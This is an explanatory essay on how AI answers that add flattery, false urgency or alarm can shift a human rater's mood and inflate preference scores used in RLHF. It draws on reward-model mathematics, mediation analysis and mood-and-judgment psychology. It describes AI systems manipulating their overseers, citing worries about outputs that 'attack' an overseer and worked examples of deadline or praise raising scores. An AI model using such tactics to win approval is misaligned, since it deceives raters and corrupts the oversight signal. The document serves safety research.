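# AI outputs that change the rater's state through flattery, urgency or alarm

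## Human ratings of AI outputs and the state of the person rating

Companies that build AI systems rely on raters to tell them which outputs are good. A rater is anyone who scores an output, picks the better of two, or approves what a system has written or proposes to do. The rater's verdict should depend on the quality of the output, but it also depends on whether the rater is tired, pleased, hurried or frightened, and the output itself can cause some of these states. For example, an answer that opens with a compliment may get a higher score partly because the compliment put the rater in a good mood.

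Developers and others use these verdicts in several ways. Paid labellers compare pairs of answers, and developers train models on their preferences. Visitors to public leaderboards vote between two answers from unnamed models, and the votes are used to rank the models. Chat products put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer, and developers use the clicks to learn what users liked. A newer use is the approval of actions by agents, which are AI systems that act as well as write. Many products require a person to read a description of a step, such as deleting files or sending a payment, and approve it before the agent proceeds. A hurried approval lets the action go ahead at once, so a single misjudgement has a more direct effect here than it does among thousands of labels in a dataset.

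Lambert (2025) writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that preference data comes from both paid workers and consumers, and that professional workforces produce the datasets for the most popular language models. AI models now also do much of the judging. Academic work finds that their labels perform about as well as human ones, but according to Lambert, the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

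### From verdicts to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known method for using human ratings to change a model. First, developers train a language model to answer users' questions, mostly by showing it examples of good answers. Second, they collect human preferences between outputs and use them to train a separate reward model, which predicts how much a person would like a given answer. Third, they adjust the language model by trial and error. It produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model produced in the first step. Raters take part only in the second step. In the third, the reward model replaces them and scores far more answers than any person could read.

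Developers now combine RLHF with other methods, including reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. According to Lambert, this leaves preference training largely for style and other preferences that are hard to quantify. He gives the example of a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. A blunt reply tells the user to practise the slides and stop overthinking, while a warmer one acknowledges the stress, suggests a single practice run and recommends rest. The warmer reply changes how its reader feels, and it may well deserve the higher rating.

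The second step needs a rule for converting choices into scores. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assigns each item a hidden strength. The probability that a judge prefers one item to another is the first item's strength divided by the two strengths added together:

P(i > j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

Strengths must be positive, so practitioners usually write each one as p = e^r, where the score r can be any number. The formula then becomes

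P(i > j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j)) = σ(r_i − r_j)

where σ, the logistic function, converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that leads by one point wins about 73% of comparisons, and one that leads by two points about 88%. Only the difference counts, so adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. To train the reward model, developers adjust it to make −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) as small as possible on average, which pushes the scores of the answers people chose above the scores of the answers they rejected.

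The formula has no term for the person judging, so whatever leads them to choose an answer counts toward that answer's strength. If answers with compliments win more comparisons because of the compliments, they get higher strength scores.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought this approach to large neural networks and likened its scores to the Elo ratings of chess players. A "human overseer" watched pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, from Atari games and simulated robots, and marked one as better, the two as equal, or the pair as impossible to compare. The contractors who did this read a task description of one or two sentences, then went through several hundred to several thousand pairs, at three to five seconds each. For some goals, such as a backflip, the researchers had no reward function to check the result against,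 so they could only watch the trained agent and decide whether it had done what they wanted.

The formula in "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" includes a 10% chance that the overseer answers at random, because people make mistakes at a steady rate even when one clip is obviously better. Under that assumption, the better clip wins at most 95 times in 100. Random mistakes pull every preference towards even odds and favour no particular behaviour. An error caused by a compliment always favours the answer containing the compliment, so the allowance for random mistakes doesn't correct for it. Such errors hardly mattered when people compared two-second clips of a simulated robot, but they matter more when people judge text addressed to them.

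### What a rater's state consists of

A rater's state is the temporary condition in which the rater judges, including mood, arousal, felt time pressure and attention. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) distinguish it from annotation conditions, which are the external circumstances of the work, such as pay, workload and the material a rater has to read. They also distinguish it from the rater's stable characteristics, such as beliefs and background, which much research has shown to affect labels. These characteristics change slowly if at all, while a state can change from one answer to the next.

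Psychologists commonly describe a feeling on two scales. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is, and arousal is how strongly it activates the person. Contentment and elation both have positive valence, but elation has much higher arousal. Gloom and panic, which are both unpleasant, differ in the same way. A single question about mood would therefore miss much of an alarming text's effect on its reader.

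Felt time pressure is the sense of having too little time to judge properly. It may not match how much time a person has or spends. A contractor may spend four seconds on a clip without feeling rushed, while a user with a free evening may feel very rushed after reading that an offer closes at midnight.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write the state into the Bradley–Terry formula. For a prompt x, two answers y and y′, and a rater in state s, the probability of preferring y becomes

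p_s(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ( r(x, y | s) − r(x, y′ | s) )

so that the same pair of answers can have different odds on a calm morning and at the end of a distressing shift. A dataset mixes verdicts from many states, and the reward model fits the average. If states vary independently from rater to rater and scatter around one stable preference, a large number of labels will mostly wash them out. A common state that pushes verdicts in one direction survives the averaging. Suppose one label in five comes from raters in a state that raises the chance of choosing a certain type of answer by 15 percentage points. An even contest then becomes 53 to 47, and the fitted score difference moves by about 0.12.

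Those figures are illustrations. The paper sets out a hypothesis and a plan for auditing it, but does not measure the effect in real preference data. The strain it considers comes from the labelling job and is present before the rater opens the answer, whereas a compliment starts to affect the rater when they read it. The formula is still useful for both cases, as is the paper's description of a preference label as "a situated record of comparative judgment" instead of a direct measurement of quality.

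### The overseer as a target

People worried about AI outputs that influence the person judging them well before there was much evidence that this happens. Paul Christiano, first author on the 2017 paper, later wrote about messages that "attack" an overseer, meaning a sequence of messages that causes the person, or an AI system trained to imitate the person, to stop behaving cooperatively. He reasoned that human judgment goes badly wrong on some inputs, for example through trickery or threats, and that a system under strong pressure to earn approval would tend to find those inputs. Adding overseers would not solve the problem, because ten people who read the same unreasonably persuasive argument are likely to fail together.

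*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a scheme in which two AI systems argue over a question and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The scheme depends heavily on the judge, and the paper lists the judge's "security vulnerabilities" as a risk, since a sufficiently capable system might talk a person into something dangerous through text alone. Irving and colleagues thought a single short sentence was unlikely to be enough, so they proposed keeping each statement short to let the opposing system point out an attempt before it succeeded.

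That safeguard seems reasonable against drastic manipulation but much weaker against the milder kind, because a compliment or a deadline fits into one short sentence. A labeller who scores a single answer also has no second system to object to it.

Irving and colleagues also considered more ordinary weaknesses, chiefly belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion fits what one already believes. The psychology studies they found gave mixed results on how a judge's state affects this bias. Two reported that time pressure influenced it and a third did not. Another reported that strong negative emotion reduced it, a result the authors called somewhat counterintuitive. This evidence does not justify assuming that being upset always makes someone a worse judge.

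A year later, Irving and Askell (2019) argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that the quality of human judges was an empirical question, and one that most safety researchers lacked the training to answer. Language models of the time could not hold a serious debate, so they proposed that people play the part of the AI systems, which would let experiments on judges begin without waiting for better models. One question they listed was whether people judge calm, factual statements better than statements designed to trigger strong emotions, and they added that the reverse might be true. OpenAI's short notice announcing the paper, *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), reports that people's judgments of how wrong an action is can vary with whether the question includes the single word "morally".

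### Judging without an answer key

Irving and Askell describe a difficulty with experiments on judges. Developers most want human judgment where there is no other source of truth, since if they had one they would train on it directly. But without one, they cannot check whether the judgment was correct. For example, an assessment of a business plan, a letter of condolence or a summary of a long meeting can be better or worse, but there is usually no list of correct scores for it.

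The two authors suggested that their own experiments use questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judge does not. This gives a clean measure of error, but it does not show whether a person who judges well on such questions also judges well on questions whose answers the experimenters do not know.

The alternative is to look for signs of distorted judgment. An invariance test changes something that should not matter and checks whether the verdict stays the same. Irving and Askell describe a well-known economics study in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent about 5,000 résumés in response to real job advertisements, randomly varying whether the applicant's name sounded White or African American. The résumés were otherwise identical, and the name significantly changed the chance of a reply. The test works without knowing which applicants the employers should have called, because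 most people would agree that the decision should not depend on the name.

A tester learns less from an invariance test than from an answer key. If the verdict changes, the tester learns that something irrelevant affected it, but not which verdict was closer to the truth. A verdict that doesn't change may still be wrong, since a rater who gives every answer a seven passes every test of this kind. The test also works only if people agree that the altered feature is irrelevant, which is easier to settle for a name on a résumé than for the tone of advice.

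For example, someone who wants to open a bicycle repair shop asks an AI system to assess their business plan. The system answers that rent would take a third of expected income, that the planner's savings would cover five months of losses, and that the customer estimate rests on one busy week in June. It recommends a shorter lease. A rater scores the answer from 0 to 10. The answer has a plain version and three altered versions that make the same claims about the plan.

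| Version | What the answer adds |
|---|---|
| Plain | Nothing |
| Praising | "This is an unusually clear-sighted plan, and few first-time owners think this carefully." |
| Urgent | "You need to make this decision tonight." |
| Alarming | "Get this wrong and you will be ruined." |

"Tonight" is technically a claim too, but it is irrelevant to the merits of the plan, and nothing in the planner's request supports it. The warning of ruin restates in frightening words a risk that the plain version already covers by giving the number of months the savings would last. The rater may be the planner, scoring the answer in an app, or a paid labeller with no shop to lose, and the same added sentence will probably affect one more than the other.

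A tester would give each version to different raters, because a person who reads all four can see what changed. Suppose the plain version averages 6 and the praising version 7.5, with enough raters in each group to rule out chance. Both versions make the same claims about the plan, so the extra 1.5 points must come from the praise, even though nobody can say that 6 was the correct score. The praise may have affected the raters' mood, or it may have raised the score in another way, for example because raters believe an encouraging answer is more useful to the person who asked.

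## State set by circumstances and state caused by the output

In the bicycle-shop example, praise added 1.5 points to a score without changing any claim about the plan. Some of that rise may have come from the raters' improved mood. But raters can also be in a good mood before they read the answer, because it is Friday or the last task paid well. A good mood may raise a score whatever caused it, but testing whether mood affects scores requires a different experiment from testing whether a particular answer affects mood.

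Psychologists distinguish incidental affect, a feeling unrelated to the thing being judged, from integral affect, a feeling that the thing itself evokes. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2016) suggests that people regularly have both at once.

### A state the rater brings to the output

An externally set state is a rater state produced by something other than the output being judged, such as a supervisor's deadline, music or a bad night's sleep. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk put this kind of state into the Bradley–Terry formula to get p_s(y ≻ y′ | x), the chance that a rater in state s prefers answer y to answer y′. The state affects this comparison only if it helps one answer more than the other. If it makes the rater equally generous to every answer, it cancels out of the formula, although it would still change a score out of ten or a thumbs-up.

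Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that raters strained by prolonged distress favour answers that acknowledge feelings at once, validate them without conditions, mirror the emotion and delay practical advice. A strained rater and a rested one might then agree about a blunt answer but disagree about a warm one.

The reward model fits the average over all the raters' states:

p̄(y ≻ y′ | x) = E_s[ p_s(y ≻ y′ | x) ]

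If a fraction f of the judgments come from raters in the same state, and that state changes the probability of choosing y from p₀ to p₀ + δ, the average probability becomes p₀ + fδ. Collecting more labels under the same conditions doesn't remove fδ.

Raters who work for the same vendor, on the same schedule, may also resemble one another. In an illustration by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation leaves the average bias at fδ but makes it harder to estimate. Testing the reward model on held-out preferences from the same raters would not reveal the bias either.

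Training can then enlarge a small bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use the standard result that, for an ideally trained model, an extra score of Δr multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(Δr/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With an extra score of 0.12 and an arbitrarily chosen penalty strength of 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 3.3.

All of this is still a hypothesis. The evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderation and safety labelling, and much less is publicly known about people who rank answers. The proposed pilot study would check whether certain features of warm, validating text can be measured reliably in public models, but it could not show that a rater's state caused them. Testing that directly would require records of what each rater had seen and chosen, which companies keep private. The hypothesis would lose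 support if raters' choices remained stable through a session, after allowing for topic, model version and changes to the instructions.

The paper describes two ways distressing material could affect preference data. Workers may label violent content for one project and carry the strain into a ranking task. If so, their choices should depend on their earlier assignments. Or the ranking task may itself contain prompts about abuse or self-harm, and choices should then drift within a session as those prompts accumulate.

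Distress caused by a prompt is close to distress caused by the output, but it is still external to the output, because the rater reads the prompt before either answer and the prompt is the same for both. But if one answer describes the abuse in graphic detail and the other does not, the graphic answer adds distress of its own. The averaging formula does not cover this case, because s is drawn from a fixed mix of states regardless of which answers the rater is reading.

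### A state the output causes

An output-induced state is a rater state produced by reading the output being judged. Its size depends on what one compares it with. A truthful answer about the bicycle shop may worry the planner even when gently worded, because five months of savings is not much. The useful comparison is therefore with the plain version, which contains the same facts. Both versions cause the worry that comes from the facts, so any extra worry comes from the alarming language.

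Let V(o, s) be the average verdict raters would give output o if they were in state s. Let S(o) be the state that o produces in a rater, and let o′ be the plain version of o. Raters who read o in the ordinary way give an average verdict of V(o, S(o)), and raters who read o′ give V(o′, S(o′)). The difference between these averages is the total effect of the added wording.

To divide that total, imagine a rater who reads the altered version but stays in the state that the plain version would have produced. This rater's verdict is V(o, S(o′)), and it separates two quantities:

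effect through state = V(o, S(o)) − V(o, S(o′))

direct effect = V(o, S(o′)) − V(o′, S(o′))

They add up to the total, because V(o, S(o′)) appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign.

The urgent version of the bicycle-shop answer adds "You need to make this decision tonight." Suppose a fresh group of raters gives it 6.8 on average, a comparable group gives the plain version 5, and raters who read the urgent sentence without feeling any more hurried would also give the urgent version 5. The sentence then has no direct effect on the rating, and the whole 1.8-point increase comes from the change in the raters' state.

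The praising version could work differently. It scored 7.5, compared with 6 for the plain version. If raters whose mood did not improve would still have given the praising version 7, perhaps because they think encouragement is useful, then 1 point of the difference is a direct effect of the praise and only 0.5 comes from the change in the rater's state.

| Version | Score as read | Score if the state stayed as with the plain version | Plain score | Effect through state | Direct effect |
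|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 6.8 | 5 | 5 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Praising | 7.5 | 7 | 6 | 0.5 | 1 |

The division comes from causal statistics. Steen and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, explain it with a study in which researchers invited 1,249 unemployed people to job-search workshops and gave 552 others a booklet of tips. The workshops might reduce depression by helping people find work, or in some other way. To isolate the effect through employment, one imagines that everyone attends the workshops, then changes each person's employment status to what it would have been with the booklet alone. The resulting change in depression is the "natural indirect effect", which corresponds to the effect through the rater's state.

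Nobody can observe the imagined outcome, because a person who attends the workshops can't also have the employment status the booklet would have led to. Similarly, a rater who reads the urgent version can't also be in the state the plain version would have caused. Any estimate of V(o, S(o′)) therefore depends on assumptions, even in a randomised experiment.

The same idea can be used in training AI systems. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) consider parts of the world that are easy to manipulate and for which nobody can write down a good target, such as a person's political beliefs. They propose rewarding an AI system as if those parts had the values they would have had under some default action. If the plain version is the default in the example, the urgent answer would earn V(o, S(o′)) = 5, the same as the plain answer, so the system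 would gain nothing by adding the deadline. Farquhar and colleagues note that a system trained this way may still affect those parts as a side effect, though it has no incentive to.

Dividing an effect into direct and indirect parts does not establish which part is objectionable. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) applies this division to discrimination in hiring. The legal complaint there concerns the direct effect of an applicant's sex on the decision, not an effect that runs through qualifications. With flattery and false urgency, the indirect effect through the rater's state is the suspect one, but whether it is objectionable depends on what the rater is judging.

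### Moderator and mediator

A rater's state has a different causal role when circumstances set it than when the output causes it. *The Moderator-Mediator Variable Distinction in Social Psychological Research* (Baron and Kenny, 1986) defines a moderator as a variable that changes the strength or direction of an effect. It cites an experiment by Glass and Singer in which loud noise harmed people's performance only when they could not predict it. Predictability, which the noise did not cause, was the moderator because it determined whether the noise did harm.

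A variable affects an outcome through a mediator when it changes the mediator and the mediator then changes the outcome. In Baron and Kenny's summary, moderators specify when an effect will hold, while mediators explain how or why it occurs.

Suppose a supervisor tells half the raters to finish by noon, and the hurried raters favor a confident answer over a cautious one more strongly than the others do. Felt time pressure is then a moderator, because neither answer caused it but it changed how much the difference between them affected the scores. If instead the word "tonight" in an answer makes a rater feel hurried, and the hurry raises the score, felt time pressure is a mediator, because the output affects the verdict through it.

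Claiming that circumstances set a rater's state requires different evidence from claiming that the output caused it. Baron and Kenny criticise two sets of experiments on crowding, by Langer and Saegert and by Rodin, Solomon and Metcalf. The experimenters wanted to show that crowding bothers people because it reduces their sense of control. They varied how much control people had, for example by making it easier or harder to leave, but did not separately measure how much control people felt. They therefore lacked evidence that crowding reduced people's sense of control, as their theory required.

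Two quantities matter for an AI output. State sensitivity is how much the verdict on a fixed output changes when the rater's state changes, and a tester can study it by imposing a time limit. Induced shift is how much the output changes the rater's state compared with the plain version, and studying it requires raters to read the output. An output affects the verdict through the rater's state only if it shifts that state and the verdict responds to the shift. A labeller who is paid by the hour and has no shop to lose may read "tonight" without feeling any pressure, even if a real deadline would badly distort their scores.

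One feeling can have both roles in the same judgment. Baron and Kenny describe a design for such cases, in which the experimenter manipulates a condition and measures how people experience it. A rater who is already behind schedule might react more strongly to an output that says "tonight" than a rater with a free afternoon. The schedule would then moderate an effect that is mediated by the time pressure the rater feels.

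### Wording and state in combination

The direct effect and the effect through state can be separated in more than one way. The division used here considers the urgent answer with the hurry removed. Another would consider the plain answer with the hurry added, which is V(o′, S(o)). The two give the same result if wording and state act independently, but can give very different results if they interact.

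In the urgent example, the altered answer scores 6.8 when it makes raters feel hurried and 5 when it doesn't. Suppose the plain answer also scores 5 when raters feel just as hurried. Then neither the hurry nor the added sentence raises the score by itself. The score rises by 1.8 points only when a hurried rater reads the sentence, perhaps because an instruction to decide tonight seems helpful only to someone who feels short of time.

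Steen and Vansteelandt describe an alternative division that gives the opposite result in this case. It defines the indirect part as V(o′, S(o)) − V(o′, S(o′)), which is 5 − 5 = 0, and assigns all 1.8 points to the direct part. They also give a finer division that reports the interaction separately. If hurried raters instead rated the plain answer 6, 1 point would come from hurry alone, none from the wording alone and 0.8 from the two combined.

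Pearl gives a medical example of the same kind. A patient takes aspirin only when given a certain drug, and the drug works only with aspirin. The drug has a direct effect if aspirin is supplied, but none if the patient's aspirin is held at its usual level of zero.

The definition used here counts the combined part as an effect through state. This makes sense because the extra 1.8 points would disappear if the sentence stopped making raters feel hurried, whether or not hurry can raise a score by itself.

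### Falsehood, agreement, length and lasting persuasion

An output can mislead a rater without changing the rater's state. Suppose the system wrongly reports that no other bicycle shop operates in the town. A calm rater who believes this may score the answer higher for being informative. The false claim changed the rater's beliefs, which are not part of the rater's state as defined here. The plain version should keep the false claim, so that any pleasure the claim gives is present in both versions and does not affect the comparison. A true statement in alarming words can also raise a score, by changing the rater's state.

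Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk distinguish their subject from sycophancy. They argue that sycophancy concerns how an answer relates to a belief the user has expressed, whereas a state can alter verdicts even when no belief is at stake. This distinction is less clear when the output causes the state. A planner who already favours a long lease may give a higher score to an answer that recommends one, both because the recommendation seems correct and because being agreed with is pleasant. Only the second reason is an effect of the planner's state. An output can also please the planner without agreeing with any opinion, for example by complimenting their clear thinking.

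Long answers make people tired, and this tiredness is a state caused by the output. It differs from the effects of flattery, urgency or alarm because it comes from the amount of text, not from what the added words express. A tester can keep it out of the comparison by making the plain version the same length, with neutral sentences in place of the praise or warnings. Tiredness also outlasts the answer that caused it. By the next item it has become a state set by circumstances, since the rater is already tired whatever the next answer contains. The same is true of a good mood after a compliment.

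When comparing two answers, a rater who enjoys the praise in one may read the other in the same good mood and score it generously too. The win rate then understates how much the praise would have raised the score of an answer rated alone.

A lasting change in what someone values is not a rater state either. An answer might persuade a rater that financial security matters more than independence, and the rater would then judge other business plans differently the following week. Farquhar and colleagues are mainly concerned with lasting changes like this, such as those caused by a recommendation system that gains by making its users' preferences more predictable. The distinction depends on duration. A rater whose score returns to normal after an hour's rest was in a temporary state, but there will be borderline cases, since a person whom an app flatters daily for a year may undergo both kinds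 of change.

### A funny answer, a moving poem and a tedious proof

Suppose a user asks how sales tax works and gets an accurate explanation with several good jokes. A rater scoring accuracy gives it 9, but gives the same explanation without the jokes 8. If the extra point comes from amusement, the output has affected the score through the rater's state. Now suppose the user had asked for something funny. The rater's amusement is still a state caused by the output, but it is also how most people tell whether a joke is funny. Both cases fit the definition, and the reason to treat them differently is that the rater is answering a different question in each.

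A moving poem is an extreme case of an output that changes the rater's state. When raters score a poem for how moving it is, nearly all of its advantage over a prose summary may come from its effect on their state, as all of the urgent answer's advantage did, so the two could produce identical numbers. The poem also shows a limit of comparing an output with a plain version. It is easy to rewrite a poem to keep its claims and remove its emotional force, but the result is no longer a poem. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate an addition, whereas deleting one sentence about a deadline does.

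Even here, some of the output's effect on the score may be direct, without depending on the rater's state. An experienced editor can recognise that a poem will move other people, and score it accordingly, while feeling nothing. Similarly, a paid labeller can give a reply a high score because it would comfort a panicking user, without being comforted by it.

A correct but tedious proof can lose points because it bores the rater. Suppose it takes forty similar steps, and a bored rater gives it 7 for correctness instead of 9. If half the steps are needless repetition, the proof can be compared with a shorter version, and the effect through the rater's state is −2, assuming boredom is the only reason for the lower score. If every step is necessary, there may be no plainer version to compare it with. The proof still bores the rater, but the induced shift is a difference between two versions, so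 it has no obvious value here.

Boredom could also lead a rater to pass a bad proof that an attentive reader would have rejected. A rater who stops checking at step twelve, for example, will miss an error at step thirty. This can happen whether or not the writer or the training process aimed at it, because the effect depends on how the text changes the rater's state and, through it, the verdict.

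## How a feeling caused by a text enters the verdict on that text

A feeling can change a rater's score in different ways. A bored rater may stop checking a proof and score it after examining less of the text. A planner who enjoys a compliment may read every line and then count the pleasant feeling in the answer's favour. Psychologists call this second process feelings-as-information, and their experiments on it also show when people leave a feeling out of a judgment.

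### Feelings as evidence

*Feelings-as-Information Theory* (Schwarz, 2010) explains that people judging something ask themselves, in effect, "How do I feel about this?" instead of reviewing everything they know about it, and treat whatever they feel at that moment as part of the answer. This is often sensible, since enjoying someone's company is good evidence of liking them. But people notice their feelings more easily than the causes of those feelings, and they tend to assume that a feeling concerns whatever they are attending to. They can therefore credit a feeling to the wrong source, which is called misattribution. People count a feeling without consciously deciding to, but setting it aside, which is called discounting, usually takes a conscious decision because they have to recognise that the feeling came from something else.

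The founding experiments appeared in Schwarz and Clore (1983), *Mood, Misattribution, and Judgments of Well-Being*. In the first, 61 undergraduates sat in a small soundproofed room, supposedly for a study of memory for sound. The experimenters told some of them that earlier students had felt tense and depressed in the room, told others that earlier students had felt elated, and told the rest nothing. The students listened to short piano phrases and, to fill a 25-minute wait, described a happy or sad event from their lives in detail. They then rated their satisfaction with life on a scale where 11 meant very satisfied.

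| Event described | Told the room makes people tense | Told nothing | Told the room makes people elated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 9.6 | 8.6 | 9.7 |
| Sad | 8.6 | 5.7 | 4.4 |

Average satisfaction was 8.9 in a control group with no mood task. It was 5.7 among students who had described a sad event and heard nothing about the room, and 8.6 among those who could blame the room for their bad mood. The sad memory was equally fresh in both sad-event groups, so the result counts against the rival theory that a bad mood lowers satisfaction only by bringing other bad things to mind.

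Schwarz also reports the opposite of discounting, in which a feeling counts for more when it occurs despite something that should have prevented it. The fall from 5.7 to 4.4 fits that idea, but with about nine students in each group, it could have been due to chance. Happy students showed no discounting, and Schwarz suggests that sad moods encourage the analytic thinking needed to trace a feeling to its source. A simpler explanation is that the happy students' mood had not raised their ratings, so there was nothing to discount. Those who heard nothing about the room averaged 8.6, slightly below the control group. The experiment therefore shows an unpleasant feeling lowering a judgment, but not a pleasant one raising it.

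In the second experiment, interviewers telephoned 84 people on sunny or rainy days. Average life satisfaction was 6.57 out of 10 on sunny days and 4.86 on rainy ones, according to Feddersen, Metcalfe and Wooden (2015), who describe the sample as very small and non-random. The difference disappeared when the interviewer, pretending to call from out of town, first asked about the weather. Large samples have given much less support to the weather effect. Lucas and Lawless (*Does Life Seem Better on a Sunny Day?*, 2013) found that most daily weather conditions were unrelated to life satisfaction among more than a million Americans. However, an interview study reported in PsyPost's *Can sunshine make you happier?* did find higher satisfaction on sunnier days.

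The weather may have only a weak influence on mood, in which case these results are weak evidence about what people do with a mood once they have one. Schwarz lists several later experiments in which giving people another explanation for their mood removed its effect on a judgment. I would not rely much on the original numbers, but findings from more than one laboratory support the general pattern.

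### The question the feeling answers

A pleasant feeling does not always raise a score. Schwarz describes an experiment in which Leonard Martin and colleagues asked happy and sad people to list birds. Happy people stopped sooner than sad people when the question was whether they were satisfied with what they had done, but carried on longer when it was whether they were enjoying the task. In both cases, they took their good mood to mean yes. In another of Martin's studies, happy readers rated a sad story lower than sad readers did, presumably because a good sad story should have made them sad.

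This may explain how an alarming answer gets a better rating by making its reader feel bad. If an app asks the bicycle-shop planner whether they enjoyed the answer, their fear lowers the rating, but if it asks how useful the answer was, they may take the same fear as a sign that the answer identified something important. The type of unpleasant feeling also matters. In a national survey soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, focusing people on their fear raised their estimates of risk, while focusing them on their anger lowered them.

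Moods affect the decisions people make for themselves more than the decisions they make for others, whose feelings may differ. Moods also have less effect on experts in the subject, who have other information to rely on. A mood should therefore affect the planner's rating most, a paid labeller's less and an accountant's least, though none of the studies behind these findings involved ratings of AI outputs.

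### Noticing a feeling and discounting it

In Schwarz's account, people rely on feelings more when they have little ability or motivation to think. Albarracín and Kumkale (2003), in *Affect as Information in Persuasion*, argue that this is true only up to a point, because a person must identify a feeling as something that might bear on the judgment before deciding whether it is relevant. The feeling influences the judgment when the person completes the first step but not the second. It has no influence if they never identify it, or if they identify it and discount it.

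Thinking helps with both stages, so it has opposite effects on the outcome. As a simple illustration, let a number a between 0 and 1 stand for how much someone thinks. Suppose the chance that they notice the feeling is a, and the chance that they discount it once noticed is also a. The chance that the feeling affects their judgment is then

a × (1 − a)

which is zero at both extremes and highest, at one quarter, when a is one half. Real chances need not follow these formulas, but any similar pair gives a peak somewhere in the middle.

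To test the prediction, Albarracín and Kumkale first induced strong good or bad feelings in 162 students. Each student wrote to a friend about an experience that had made them very happy or very angry, then drank a cola or a bitter tonic water. The students then read a newsletter in favour of compulsory comprehensive exams. The experimenters varied the students' ability to think about it by playing a loud conversation to half of them as they read. They varied motivation to do so by saying either that the students would have to take the exams themselves or that only future students would. A second experiment, with 164 students, used a newsletter against the exams, which repeated objections most students already held.

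The table gives the average attitude of students in the good-feeling group minus that of the bad-feeling group, on a scale from −5 to 5. A positive number means good feelings made students agree more with the newsletter.

| Quiet enough to concentrate | Exams would affect the reader | Newsletter for exams | Newsletter against exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | −1.2 | −0.4 |
| Yes | No | 1.2 | 1.1 |
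| No | Yes | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| No | No | −0.7 | −0.3 |

The four positive differences were statistically significant, and all came from students who had either ability or motivation but not both. The only other significant difference was the −1.2, where feeling had the opposite effect. The overall pattern was clear in the first experiment but marginal in the second (p = 0.06). A further study of 80 students, with three levels of distraction, found a difference of 0.9 at the middle level and −0.1 at each of the other two.

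The third experiment was designed to move people from one stage to the next. All 140 students were told that the exams would not affect them. Half were also told to notice their emotions as they read and to separate their mood from their reaction to the newsletter. Among students who could concentrate, this instruction changed the effect of feeling from 1.3 to −1.0, and the students reported more discounting. Among distracted students, it changed the effect from −0.2 to 1.5, making them more susceptible to their feelings. These students reported noticing their feelings more but not discounting them more.

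People who could concentrate and had a stake in the exams may have escaped the influence of mood because they were too absorbed in the newsletter to notice how they felt. Albarracín and Kumkale concede that this is plausible, and their third experiment did not include such people. The −1.2 in the first experiment is some evidence against it, since people who had not noticed a feeling would have no reason to correct for it, let alone overcorrect. The smaller −0.4 in the second experiment does not help settle the question.

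The attitude scale is a more serious limit here. Four of its six items asked how voting for the exams made the student feel, such as whether it improved or ruined their mood. In the second experiment, those four items alone gave a much clearer result (p = 0.0001) than the whole scale. Feelings may affect such a scale far more than they would affect a score for accuracy. However, in some of the middle conditions, feelings also influenced votes in a mock referendum, and they changed students' overall attitudes without much change in their beliefs about what the exams would lead to. A rater could likewise agree with every assessment of an answer's individual claims and still give the answer a higher overall score.

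A moderate level of thought is also hard to identify in advance. Earlier work by Petty and colleagues found that mood affected attitudes at both levels of motivation they studied. Albarracín and Kumkale reply that both levels probably involved moderate thought, because the topics mattered little to the participants. That may be right, but without a separate measure of thinking, many different results can fit a theory in which mood has the most influence at moderate levels of thought. A labeller working in a quiet room on other people's business plans seems closest to the students who could concentrate but had no personal stake in the topic, and those students did use their mood in their judgments.

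### Two feelings at once and leftover arousal

The letter and the drink produced incidental affect. Most experiments use such feelings because, Schwarz explains, they can vary while the object stays the same. An integral feeling always arrives with the features of the object that caused it, so a researcher cannot easily separate their effects. Schwarz thinks people use both kinds of feeling in the same way, and that integral feelings are usually valid information about one's own reaction.

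Västfjäll and colleagues consider how a feeling caused by an object combines with an unrelated mood, and find three patterns in earlier research. The mood may carry over to the object, so that a happy person likes it more. It may instead serve as a contrast, as when people found funny film clips better after an unpleasant film than after a pleasant one. Or the two feelings may add together, with opposite feelings cancelling out. The researchers propose that the feelings add together when people do not know where the mood came from, and that carry-over or contrast occurs when its source is easier to recognise.

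Västfjäll and colleagues also argue that an unrelated mood matters most when the object being judged causes only weak or vague feelings. In a study of charitable giving, people in a good mood gave more than people in a bad mood when the recipient was an unidentified victim, but not when the recipient had a name and a photograph. They call this single study initial support for their argument. If the same holds for AI outputs, a rater's existing mood would affect the score of a bland answer more than that of a frightening one.

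Their account concerns valence, but arousal can also carry over. Dolf Zillmann's theory of excitation transfer holds that arousal left over from one event can strengthen a person's reaction to the next. Someone whose heart is still pounding from a run for the bus might react more angrily than usual to a rude remark. Schwarz and Clore write in *Mood as Information* (2003) that Zillmann's work showed that arousal affected unrelated judgments only when people were unaware of its source. They add that anger may be most likely to affect other judgments once it has faded into a general irritation that no longer seems to be about anything specific.

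Excitation transfer could work within a single output as well as between outputs. Suppose an answer opens by warning the planner of ruin and then proposes a shorter lease. Arousal from the warning might persist as the planner reads the proposal and strengthen their relief at it. They would then attribute that relief to the proposal, though the warning partly caused it. This is a prediction from the theory, since Zillmann was not studying ratings of text.

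### Feelings that change how much a person checks

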